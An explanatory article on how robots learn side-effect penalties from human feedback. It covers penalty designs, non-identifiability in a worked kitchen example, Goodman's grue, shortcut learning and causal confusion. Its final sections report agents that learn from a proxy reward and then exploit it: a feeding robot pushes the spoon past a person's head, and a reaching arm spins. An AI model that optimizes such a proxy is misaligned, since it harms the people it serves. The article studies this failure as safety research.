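# Which property a learned side-effect penalty tracks: spurious features and abstraction

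## What a learned side-effect penalty is

In artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, the broken vase is a side effect. A side effect is negative if people object to it. Many side effects bother nobody, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that an agent need not avoid one that everybody likes.

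Engineers can discourage negative side effects by using a penalty function, which assigns penalties to states or actions, alongside the task reward. They can write this function in advance, or the agent can learn it from people's approval, corrections or demonstrations. Learning it spares engineers from listing everything that could go wrong, which Amodei and colleagues doubt anyone could do. But the agent then has to infer what people object to in general from a limited number of judgments.

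Most work on the subject describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and usually a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy maximizes expected reward. If the agent is rewarded only for delivering the box, and walking through the vase saves one step, an agent with an optimal policy walks through the vase.

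*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward an agent ought to have into a task part and an environment part. Designers find the task part fairly easy to write because they are building the agent for a specific job. The environment part, which a penalty function stands in for, is much easier to get wrong because it has to cover everything else the agent might do to its surroundings.

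### Penalties designed in advance

A designed penalty usually measures how much the agent has changed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, break such a penalty into a baseline state, which serves as the point of comparison, and a deviation measure, which turns the difference into a number. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

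where r is the task reward, s′ the state after the action, b the baseline state, d the deviation and β a weight. With a suitable β the agent takes the longer way round a vase but still breaks eggs for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for the eggs.

If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty also covers changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small test worlds, the agent moves a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, an agent can take a vase off a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have smashed without it. A stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its last action, removes that incentive.

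The deviation measure is a separate choice. One option is to penalize the agent if it can no longer get back to the baseline, but then breaking one vase and breaking a hundred receive the same maximum penalty. Relative reachability instead averages, over all states, how much harder each is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions and adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to score on each of them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this method with a designated baseline action as the point of comparison.

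All of these measures track the size of a change, which is only loosely related to whether people mind it. Lindner and colleagues argue that a deviation measure still needs some notion of value, because an impact can be neutral or positive. If a robot takes somebody's pan off the stove and leaves it in the hall, a measure that penalizes only irreversible changes gives no penalty, whatever the owner thinks, because the robot could carry the pan back. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, an office robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones, even though removing either is a change of about the same physical size.

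In 2016, Amodei and colleagues contrasted defining a side-effect penalty with learning one. They suggested learning it by training over many tasks, so that a painting robot and a cleaning robot could share a penalty for knocking over furniture. The methods below learn the penalty from human feedback instead.

### From feedback to a penalty

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a complete pipeline for learning such a penalty. The robot starts with a model that is good enough for its task but contains nothing about side effects, so at first it treats every action as harmless. The paper covers only immediate side effects, so leaving a window open that lets in rain three hours later would not count.

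The robot first collects feedback, which can come in several formats:

- **Approval.** The robot picks actions at random in the states it has chosen to ask about, and the person approves or disapproves each one.
- **Correction.** The robot carries out its ordinary plan under supervision, and the person steps in with an acceptable action when needed. The robot then records every other action in that state as unacceptable.
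- **Ranking.** The person picks the safer of two actions. The robot records the chosen one as acceptable and the other as unacceptable.
- **Demonstration.** The person shows a safe action in each state, and the robot records its own planned action as unacceptable wherever the two differ.

Approval and correction also have annotated versions, in which the person also says how bad the effect was. Another format is based on where the person is looking.

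Some of these conventions put errors into the data before any learning starts. When two ranked actions are both harmless, or both harmful, the pipeline picks one at random and labels the other unacceptable. If a demonstrator goes left round a table when going right would have been just as safe, going right is labelled unacceptable. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the person answers accurately, but these conventions can still produce a wrong label from an accurate answer.

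Next, the robot converts all the feedback into three labels: no side effect, mild and severe. It labels an unacceptable action "severe" unless the person said it was mild. So if the person disapproves without saying how bad the action was, a small nuisance and a disaster get the same label.

The robot now has labels only for the states it asked about, so it trains a random forest to predict a label for every action in every state. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that each sort cases by a series of tests on their features. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines their predictions. Anand and Saisubramanian say that any other classifier would do. The pipeline then turns the labels into penalties of 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one.

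Finally, the robot plans with a weighted sum of the task reward and the learned penalty. The experiments set both weights to 1 and minimize costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A penalty is zero or positive, and higher is worse, so it is added to a cost or subtracted from a reward. The published formula adds the two terms, so if the task term were a reward to maximize, a severe side effect would earn a bonus of 10.

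In one of the test worlds, a robot crosses a grid and incurs a penalty of 1 for each move. Breaking a vase on carpet is a mild side effect, and breaking one on a hard floor is severe. If we ignore that moves in this world sometimes fail, the robot will take up to four extra moves to avoid breaking a vase on carpet and up to nine to avoid breaking one on a hard floor. It is indifferent at five and ten extra moves, respectively.

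Answering questions takes time, so the robot also has to decide which states to ask the person about. It groups states with similar features into clusters and begins by asking the same number of questions about each cluster. After every round, it compares the person's labels with its previous model's predictions. In the next batch, it asks more questions about clusters where the model was further off, and at least one about every cluster. The robot chooses the feedback format based on how informative each format has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to answer.

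The results are encouraging but limited. In a simulated city where the robot should keep off the grass, the average cost of finishing the task was 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects, 49.2 for one with the learned penalty and 51.4 for one given the true penalty from the start. The 49.2 figure has a large standard error (13.7). Correction worked with the fewest questions of any single feedback format, but it requires a person to watch the robot. All four test worlds were simulations, and the feedback came from a program or, in an Atari game, from an existing dataset of recorded play, rather than from live participants.

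### Task first, with a slack

A weighted sum requires somebody to decide how many steps a vase is worth. An older formulation by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein avoids this decision. They presented it in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) and worked it out at length in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022). It ranks the task strictly above side effects, which is known as a lexicographic ordering. The agent first finds out how well it could do the task if it ignored side effects. It then looks for the policy with the lowest side-effect penalty among those that give up no more than a fixed amount of task value, called the slack.

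If the slack is zero, the agent can avoid side effects only by choosing among policies that are equally good for the task. To find the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether, Saisubramanian and colleagues solve the problem once as given and once with every harmful action disabled, then take the difference. Suppose the shortest route for pushing a box takes 20 moves and crosses a rug, and the shortest route that stays off the rug takes 23, so the slack needed is 3. If the rug covers the whole floor, the second problem has no solution, and the user must set the slack by hand. In their experiments with unavoidable side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15% of the expected cost of the task.

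The slack is in the same units as the task, so a user can understand it without deciding how many moves a vase is worth. It also caps the total detour. With a slack of 3, the robot takes at most three extra moves in expectation, however many vases are in the way, whereas under a weighted sum each additional vase can justify a longer detour. But as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge, the agent will use up the whole slack even for a trivial reduction in side effects.

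Putting the task first makes sense only if the side effects are tolerable, and Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses the opposite order. In its example, an agent that minimizes risk before cost takes a longer path that never enters an unsafe region, while an agent with a penalty crosses part of that region.

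### What the features leave out

The weighted sum and the slack both determine how much a penalty counts in planning. Neither helps if the penalty applies to the wrong things. Whether it does depends on the model that extends the person's labels to new cases, which uses only the features its designers supply.

In the vase world, a state has four features: two coordinates, whether there is a vase, and whether there is carpet. Anand and Saisubramanian train the forest on only the last two, which leaves three cases: no vase, a vase on carpet, and a vase on a hard floor. One answer about a vase on a hard floor therefore applies to every other such vase. This is efficient if all vases matter equally, but it gives an heirloom the same penalty as a jam jar used as a vase.

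A missing feature can also make the feedback contradictory. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this with the box and the rug by removing the type of surface from the features and keeping only whether the robot was pushing the box. Pushing was now fine in some training examples and harmful in others, but the remaining feature couldn't distinguish them, and the robot became worse at avoiding side effects. A simulated car that should slow down at puddles had the same problem when speed was its only remaining feature. In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), the same group explicitly states the assumption that side effects have to correlate with the features the agent has.

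Hand-written rewards have this limitation too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot can compute the distance between objects from their positions but needs other evidence to judge cleanliness, and that conditions nobody measures stay unprotected. Learned rewards have a further problem with unfamiliar objects. According to *GIFT* (2026), a reward function learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush may give arbitrary values to states that contain molding clay, even when both objects have the same role in the task.

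### Ana's kitchen

Suppose a robot is tidying a kitchen for a woman called Ana. It describes each object by four yes/no attributes, which are whether it is fragile, belongs to somebody, is red, and is on the left shelf. The robot uses the plain approval format to ask about moving three objects. Ana disapproves of moving her red glass vase and her red china cup, both on the left shelf, and approves of moving a blue plastic box that is on the floor and belongs to nobody. Plain disapproval counts as severe, so the penalties are 10, 10 and 0. The robot then comes across three new objects.

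| Object | Fragile | Owned | Red | On left shelf | Penalty for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's red glass vase | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10 |
| Ana's red china cup | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10 |
| Blue plastic box | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Red sponge | no | no | yes | no | unknown |
| Clear wine glass | yes | no | no | no | unknown |
| Ana's steel pan | no | yes | no | no | unknown |

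The vase and the cup have identical descriptions, so the second answer adds no information about which attribute matters. Any one of the four attributes is enough to distinguish the vase and the cup from the box.

Whether a new object is "similar" to the vase depends on what the robot records. If it recorded only color, the sponge would have the same description as the vase and get a penalty of 10, while the wine glass and the pan would match the box and get 0. If it recorded only ownership, the pan would get the penalty of 10.

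With all four attributes, the answer depends on how one measures difference. Each new object differs from the box in one attribute and from the vase in three, so by a simple count all three are closer to the box, and the robot should be free to move them. The Jaccard distance, which Anand and Saisubramanian use to cluster states, ignores attributes that both objects lack. It is the fraction of the remaining attributes that only one of the objects has. The sponge and the vase share one attribute out of four, so their distance is 0.75. The sponge and the box share none out of one, so their distance is 1. The same holds for the wine glass and the pan, so by this measure all three new objects are closer to the vase. Ana's answers are consistent with both measures.

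## Why a few penalized examples do not settle which property matters

Ana's answers leave much more undecided than how to measure similarity. With only four yes/no attributes, we can count every rule that fits what she has told the robot.

The four attributes can combine in 16 ways, but the three labeled objects cover only two of them. The vase and the cup have all four attributes, and the box has none. Ana has not judged any object with one of the other 14 combinations, such as the sponge, the wine glass or the pan.

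Suppose the robot considers only "and" rules, which penalize moving an object if it has every attribute on a given list. There are 15 possible lists, from "fragile" alone to all four attributes together. All 15 rules fit Ana's answers, because the vase and the cup have all four attributes and the box has none. If the robot considers every possible yes/no rule, each rule can assign "penalty" or "no penalty" to each of the 16 combinations of attributes, which makes 2^16 = 65,536 rules. Ana's answers fix two of those assignments and leave 2^14 = 16,384 rules.

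Even the four simplest rules give different penalties for the new objects.

| Rule: penalize an object if it is | Red sponge | Clear wine glass | Ana's steel pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| fragile | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| owned | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| red | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| on the left shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The data fit several hypotheses that differ on new cases, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Which answer most of the fitting rules give depends on the hypothesis space, the set of rules the robot considers, so going with the majority doesn't solve the problem. Only one of the 15 "and" rules penalizes moving the wine glass. Another 15 rules, the "or" rules, penalize an object that has any attribute on a list. They all fit Ana's answers too, but 8 of them penalize moving the wine glass. Of the 16,384 unrestricted rules, exactly half do. The same counts hold for the sponge and the pan. A robot that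 treats all yes/no rules as equally likely therefore learns nothing about a combination Ana has not judged, however many others she has.

If the robot can also tell individual objects apart, another rule that fits every answer so far is to penalize moving only this vase and this cup. That rule would let the robot move everything else in the house without penalty.

More objects with all four attributes would add as little as the cup did, since 15 "and" rules and 16,384 rules overall would still remain. An object that breaks the correlation is much more useful. Suppose she disapproves of moving her clear glass jug, which stands on the floor. This rules out every "and" rule that includes color or shelf, leaving "fragile", "owned" and "fragile and owned". Asking her about objects with only one of those two attributes would separate these three. But her disapproval about the jug only halves the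 number of unrestricted rules, to 8,192, and leaves the other 13 combinations undetermined.

### Smaller categories gain more from each example

People don't treat all the rules that fit the examples alike, as counting does. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a child who hears somebody call a Dalmatian named Max a "dog". The word could mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all spotted things, Max alone, or dogs first seen before next Monday together with cats first seen later. Children still learn such words from a few examples, usually without anyone telling them what is not a dog.

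Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis h about what a word covers has a prior probability p(h), which is how plausible it is before any examples. The likelihood p(X | h) is the probability of getting the examples X if h is correct. The posterior probability, which is how plausible h is after the examples, is proportional to the product of the two:

p(h | X) ∝ p(X | h) · p(h)

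If somebody picks n examples at random from the things the word covers, and may pick the same thing twice, the likelihood is

p(X | h) = (1 / size(h))^n

provided that all the examples belong to h, and 0 otherwise. Here size(h) is the number of things in the category. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Dalmatians are a smaller category than dogs, so each Dalmatian among the examples favors "Dalmatian" over "dog". No example has ruled out "dog", but if the word did mean dogs in general, getting four Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence.

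To apply this to the kitchen, suppose Ana's household has 40 objects, of which 10 are fragile, 20 belong to somebody, 5 are red and 8 are on the left shelf. Suppose also Ana herself picked the vase and the cup, at random, as examples of things to leave alone. The box has none of the four attributes, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

| Property | Objects | Likelihood of two examples | Posterior with equal priors | Posterior with priors for color and place cut to a hundredth |
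|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 1/25 | 59% | 3% |
| On the left shelf | 8 | 1/64 | 23% | 1% |
| Fragile | 10 | 1/100 | 15% | 77% |
| Owned | 20 | 1/400 | 4% | 19% |

With equal priors, each hypothesis's posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of all four likelihoods. For red this is 0.04 / 0.0681, or 59%. Red has the highest posterior only because so few things in the house are red.

The probability that Ana would mind the robot moving a new object is the sum of the posteriors of all the properties the object has. Each of the three new objects has just one of these properties, so the expected penalty is 5.9 for the sponge, 1.5 for the wine glass and 0.4 for the pan. If each step subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, the robot would take up to five extra steps to leave a sponge undisturbed but only one for a wine glass.

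The last column instead assumes that people rarely object to a thing being moved on account of its color or the shelf it is on, so it gives those two properties a hundredth of the prior weight of the others. The expected penalty is now 7.7 for the wine glass, 1.9 for the pan and 0.3 for the sponge. Ana's examples are the same in both calculations, so the prior alone accounts for the difference.

Under the size principle, more examples of the same kind can shift the odds toward the wrong property. There are half as many red objects as fragile ones, so each further example that is both red and fragile doubles the odds of "red" against "fragile". With the second prior, the odds favor "fragile" by 100 to 1 at first and by 25 to 1 after two examples. After the seventh, "red" is more probable. The house has only five red objects, so some of those seven examples would have to be repeats, which the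 formula counts as new evidence.

### Who chose the examples

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people generalize in this way. They showed 22 students photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles, labeled some with invented words such as "fep", and asked the students to pick out the other feps. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, the students extended the word to an average of 76% of the test objects that were the same basic kind of thing but a different variety, such as dogs of other breeds. Averaged over the same three categories, this fell to 16% after three nearly identical examples, and was 91% after three examples of different varieties, such as three breeds of dog.

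The drop from 76% to 16% is hard to explain if people only eliminate hypotheses, because the two extra Dalmatians rule out none. It is less clear how general the size principle is. Peterson (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, calls the case for treating it as a law of generalization "far from conclusive".

For a household robot, where the examples come from matters more. The students could assume that somebody had picked the feps to show them what the word meant, and Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge that the size principle is only as reasonable as the assumption of random sampling from the category. In the approval format, the robot picks the objects and Ana only approves or disapproves. If the robot asks about two red things because its route through the kitchen took it past one shelf, it can't infer anything about Ana from the fact that it asked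 about two red things.

In that case every rule that fits gives Ana's answers a probability of 1, so the posterior is the same as the prior. With equal priors, each of the four properties stays at 25%. With the reduced priors for color and place, "fragile" and "owned" get about 49.5% each, and the expected penalty is about 5 for both the wine glass and the pan. A robot that applied the size principle to questions it had chosen itself would be treating its own choices as evidence about the rule. If Ana volunteers an example, her choice carries some information, although she may well pick the most valuable or the nearest object instead of a random one.

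### Where a prior could come from

The calculation included only four hypotheses. If we add a rule that names the vase and the cup individually, with the same prior as the rest, its posterior is 79%, because it covers only two objects and so has a likelihood of 1/4. The robot would then conclude that Ana probably doesn't mind it moving anything else. Xu and Tenenbaum make the general point that if every possible set of objects has the same prior, the best hypothesis is always the one that contains only the examples. A learner can generalize only if its prior puts most of the weight on relatively few hypotheses.

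The choice of hypothesis space is therefore part of the prior. An engineer who gives the robot four attributes has assigned a prior of zero to weight, price and whether an object came from Ana's grandmother, and no answer from Ana can change that. Her answers can, however, raise a low prior. If Ana were unusually attached to her red things and disapproved of moving the sponge, "red" would go from 3% to 100% among the four hypotheses, because the other three don't cover the sponge.

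The factor of a hundred is invented, but a robot could estimate something like it from experience. If people in many other households had often objected to robots moving fragile things and hardly ever to robots moving red ones, a new robot could start with those proportions. The training across many tasks that Amodei and colleagues suggested could provide this experience. Observing objects without any feedback might also help, since objects that are alike in many ways are more likely to share another property that matters. Both approaches require an earlier decision about how to describe the objects, which raises the same problem of choosing which properties matter.

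### Goodman's riddle

Philosophers knew about this problem long before anyone tried to train a household robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes two versions of it from Goodman's work. One concerns Rudolf Carnap's proposal to reconstruct qualities such as colors using only a record of which experiences partly resemble one another. Carnap's method groups experiences that all resemble each other. Goodman pointed out that if green appears only where black also appears, the method finds black but misses green. He called this the constant companionship difficulty. Fragility, ownership, redness and the left shelf are constant companions in everything Ana has judged, although a single suitable object would separate any two of them.

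Goodman's better-known version, the new riddle of induction, is harder to resolve. He defined something as "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses make incompatible predictions about emeralds first examined after t. In Ana's kitchen, a rule that penalizes moving fragile things until New Year and soft things afterwards fits every answer that supports "fragile" this year. Asking about the wine glass would separate "fragile" from "red" today, but no question before New Year can separate "fragile" from this rule. There are infinitely many such rules, which switch on different dates and to different properties, so questions alone can't rule them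 out.

Goodman argued that a ban on hypotheses that mention a particular time or place would rule out different hypotheses depending on the language one starts with. His word "bleen", the counterpart of "grue", applies to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", green things are grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. The two languages are symmetrical, so no test of form or meaning picks out the right one. A robot's basic words are the features its designers gave it, so a rule is simple for the robot only relative to those features.

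Goodman's own solution was to look at past use. People have made far more predictions using "green" than "grue", so "green" is better entrenched, and a hypothesis that uses it overrides a "grue" hypothesis with an equally good record. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution is inadequate too. Even if it works for emeralds, it doesn't settle Ana's case, because "fragile", "owned" and "red" are all ordinary, well-entrenched words. When two conflicting hypotheses have equal support and neither overrides the other, Goodman's definitions make both "nonprojectible", meaning nobody is yet entitled to extend either to new cases. Giving "red" a lower prior requires knowledge of what people tend to object to.

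Another reply is that people can learn from a few examples because they start with similar priors. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connects Goodman's puzzle to people's innate flair for natural kinds, which are groupings such as "emerald" or "raven" whose members belong together. Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Quine calls the sense of similarity an animal endowment, presumably a product of natural selection, that changes as a person matures. If Ana and a houseguest find the same things similar, the guest can learn a lot from two examples, because Ana's rule is probably one of the few that would occur to the guest.

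This plausibly explains why grue-like rules cause little trouble in daily life. The robot has no such history, so someone has to build the shared prior into it or it has to learn one from people. Even with a shared prior, the robot could settle on either "fragile" or "owned", since both are good reasons to leave a vase alone. A houseguest told only about the vase and the cup might also hesitate over the steel pan.

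### What unlimited data would leave open

So far the robot has had only three answers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain unknown about a reward function even if a learner had infinitely much data of a given type. They treat each type of data as a function f, which takes the true reward function R and returns everything the learner could ever observe. If f(R₁) = f(R₂) for two different reward functions, no amount of that data can distinguish them, and the reward function is only partially identifiable.

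This ambiguity is harmless if all reward functions that give the same data also give the same result for whatever the learner wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. In a house where every fragile object was also owned, red and on the left shelf, and nothing else had any of those attributes, all four single-attribute rules would produce the same behavior. Which rule the robot had learned would matter only once the house contained an object with some of the attributes but not others, such as a red sponge.

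The type of data determines what remains ambiguous. Demonstrations by an optimal expert show which actions are best, but many reward functions make the same actions best. For comparisons between pairs of behaviors, Skalse and colleagues found that a person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. They assume Boltzmann noise, under which the person errs more often when the two options are close in value. Over infinitely many repetitions, the error rate then shows how much the options differ in value, whereas error-free comparisons show only how they rank.

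Knowing how side effects rank in severity is not enough to choose between actions when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot knows only that a severe side effect is worse than a mild one, and must choose between a certain mild effect and a 40% chance of a severe one. If the penalties are 5 for the mild effect and 10 for the severe one, the risky option is better because its expected penalty is 4. If the severe penalty is 20 instead, the expected penalty is 8 and the certain mild effect is better. Doubling only the penalties can also change the best policy, whereas doubling all the rewards, including the task reward, does not.

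Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied are good enough for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment, though error-free comparisons are a notable exception. The sources are much less adequate if the robot learns in one environment and works in another. One of their theorems covers the case in which the same action has different consequences in the two environments. Suppose that moving a cup breaks it half the time in a house with hard floors and one time in ten in a house with carpets. The true penalty is 10 if the cup breaks and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty on hard floors is 5. A penalty of 0 for a broken cup and 10 for an intact one has the same expected value on hard floors. If the data depend only on expected values, the robot can't tell these two penalties apart, but on carpet the true one has an expected value of 1 and the other has 9. Other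 pairs of numbers that average 5 on hard floors can give any expected value on carpet.

The theorem applies only if the reward can depend on the outcome of an action. If the robot penalizes the act of moving the cup rather than its outcome, it can't confuse the outcomes in this way, but it will apply the penalty of 5 it learned on hard floors to carpet, where the correct penalty is 1.

Skalse and colleagues say that when the two environments contain very different situations, no guarantee is possible and the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to prefer one rule that fits the data over another. Ana's robot is in this position with the sponge, the wine glass and the pan. A Bayesian prior is an explicit example of an inductive bias. A neural network's bias is harder to inspect because it comes from the network's design and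 training, not from a written list of probabilities.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each rules out possibilities that the other doesn't. In a single environment, though, most sources leave similar ambiguities, so adding demonstrations to comparisons may not help much. They suggest collecting data in several environments. For the robot, that might mean getting answers in a second kitchen where the red things are plastic and the fragile things are clear. Their results assume unlimited data from people who behave exactly as the learning algorithm expects, and don't show how much a small set of real answers would reduce the ambiguity.

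## How a learned cost comes to depend on the wrong feature

Ana's three answers fit thousands of rules, but training has to end with one of them. To see which, suppose the robot works from camera images instead of a list of yes/no attributes. Color is easy to read from an image, because a red vase covers a large patch of it in red pixels. Fragility is harder, since the robot has to work it out from faint cues such as highlights and thin edges. We can leave out ownership and the shelf to keep the arithmetic short, and write the robot's prediction as

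predicted penalty = w₁ · c + w₂ · f

where c is 3 for a red object and 0 for any other, and f is 1 for a fragile object and 0 for any other. The larger number stands for the stronger signal. Both weights start at 0.

The robot learns by gradient descent on the squared error. At each step it changes each weight in proportion to the current error and to the strength of that weight's signal, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. When the weights reach 3 and 1, the robot predicts 3·3 + 1·1 = 10 for the vase and for the cup, and it still predicts 0 for the box. These predictions match everything Ana has told it. With the same weights, it predicts a penalty of 9 for the red sponge and 1 for the clear wine glass.

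Color got most of the weight because it accompanied fragility in every example and was easier to detect. More training on the same answers changes nothing, because the error is zero and so the gradient is too. More red, fragile objects wouldn't help either, because the robot already predicts 10 for them. Ana's clear glass jug would help, because the robot predicts 1 for it and she objects. The only weights that fit all four answers are then 0 for color and 10 for fragility.

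### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave this kind of failure its common name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on test data collected in the same way, but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Rules based on shape, or on the number of white pixels, would have fit the training pictures equally well.

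Opportunities for shortcuts often arise because things appear together in the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can find cows by looking for grass. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that recognized which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and based its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate. They argue that much larger datasets rarely remove such opportunities. They also point out that cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. Similarly, an animal that has learned that a flash of light means food sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts food just as well.

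In the kitchen, color and fragility predict Ana's answers equally well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it), and tests whether networks rely on the more available feature even when it is less predictive. In one experiment, the less available feature indicated the right label 90% of the time and the more available one 85%, but the more available one had 64 times the amplitude. The networks relied on the more available feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Similarly, in pictures of a circle and a square, a standard image network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels, even if that shape's color was the less reliable guide to the label.

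Linear models were relatively free of this bias. The kitchen model is also linear, but Ana's answers include no case in which color and fragility disagree. The datasets that Hermann and colleagues generated include many cases in which the features disagree, and a linear model could use them to correct its weights. The nonlinear networks were trained on the same cases and still relied too heavily on the easier feature, so a few objects that break the correlation may not be enough for a robot that learns from images.

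### When the agent starts to act

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies behavioral cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert sees. In the paper's example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But once the network is driving, its actions affect what it sees next, whereas a classifier's predictions usually don't. The light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. A network with the dashboard masked has to predict braking from the pedestrians in view, and it drives better even though it has less information.

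De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the observations in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's moves more accurately on recordings not used in training, but scored lower when it played. They found the same pattern in another group's published driving results. In simulation, a driving model given the car's past positions predicted the expert better than a model without them, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

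Each of n observed variables may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2^n possible sets of causes, or 16 for Ana's four attributes. Their remedy is to train a single network that can act on any of these sets, then find the right set by experiment. The learner either asks the expert about states in which the candidate policies would act differently, or runs the candidates and compares their rewards. The second option is a poor fit for side effects, because the robot would have to cause damage to learn which policies are harmful.

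*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that the earlier method has to cover exponentially many causal structures, and that it was demonstrated in simplified environments with the misleading variable added on purpose. The 2020 paper handles only one misleading variable, the previous action, and its own method needs no interaction with the environment during training. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead use the ability to choose the starting state, and mask variables that don't influence the expert. In a kitchen, somebody could put the vase on another shelf before a demonstration begins. That would separate the shelf from the vase's other attributes, but it wouldn't separate being red, being fragile and belonging to Ana from one another.

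### Rewards that pass their tests

Behavioral cloning copies actions directly. A penalty function is closer to a learned reward, which the robot first fits to human judgments and then plans against. The most thorough study of shortcuts in this setting is by Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their learner receives pairs of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, with a label for the better one in each pair. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that trajectory B is preferred to trajectory A is

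P(A ≺ B) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the sums of the rewards along each trajectory. If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%, and if B's is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the neural network that computes the rewards to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The labels therefore constrain only how the reward ranks the compared trajectories, and the network can assign any reward to behavior that appears in none of them.

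The three main tasks were simulations. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues mixed random actions into an expert policy at six rates, from none to all, and recorded 324 trajectories. They compared every pair using the task's known true reward, which gave 52,326 labels, so the labels in the main experiment contained no human error. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

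| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues showed that the poor success rates came from the learned rewards themselves, not from a failure to maximize them. They used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In Feeding, the first policy scored 277, while the second scored 124 despite being far better at the task. The order was the same in the other two tasks.

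The Feeding robot shows how this can happen without any irrelevant feature. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In almost all the recorded trajectories, the spoon approached from in front of the face, where the signed difference in position shrinks with the distance. Suppose the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, a signed difference of +10 cm. Moving it to the mouth lowers both to 0. Moving it another 10 cm in the same direction raises the distance back to 10 cm but lowers the signed difference to −10 cm. The network had learned to reward a lower signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

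In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. High speed had coincided with high reward slightly more often than not in the recordings, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. The weight had little effect on how the network ranked recorded trajectories. But the new policy spun the arm much faster than in any recording, so even with a small weight, speed outweighed the rest of the network's reward.

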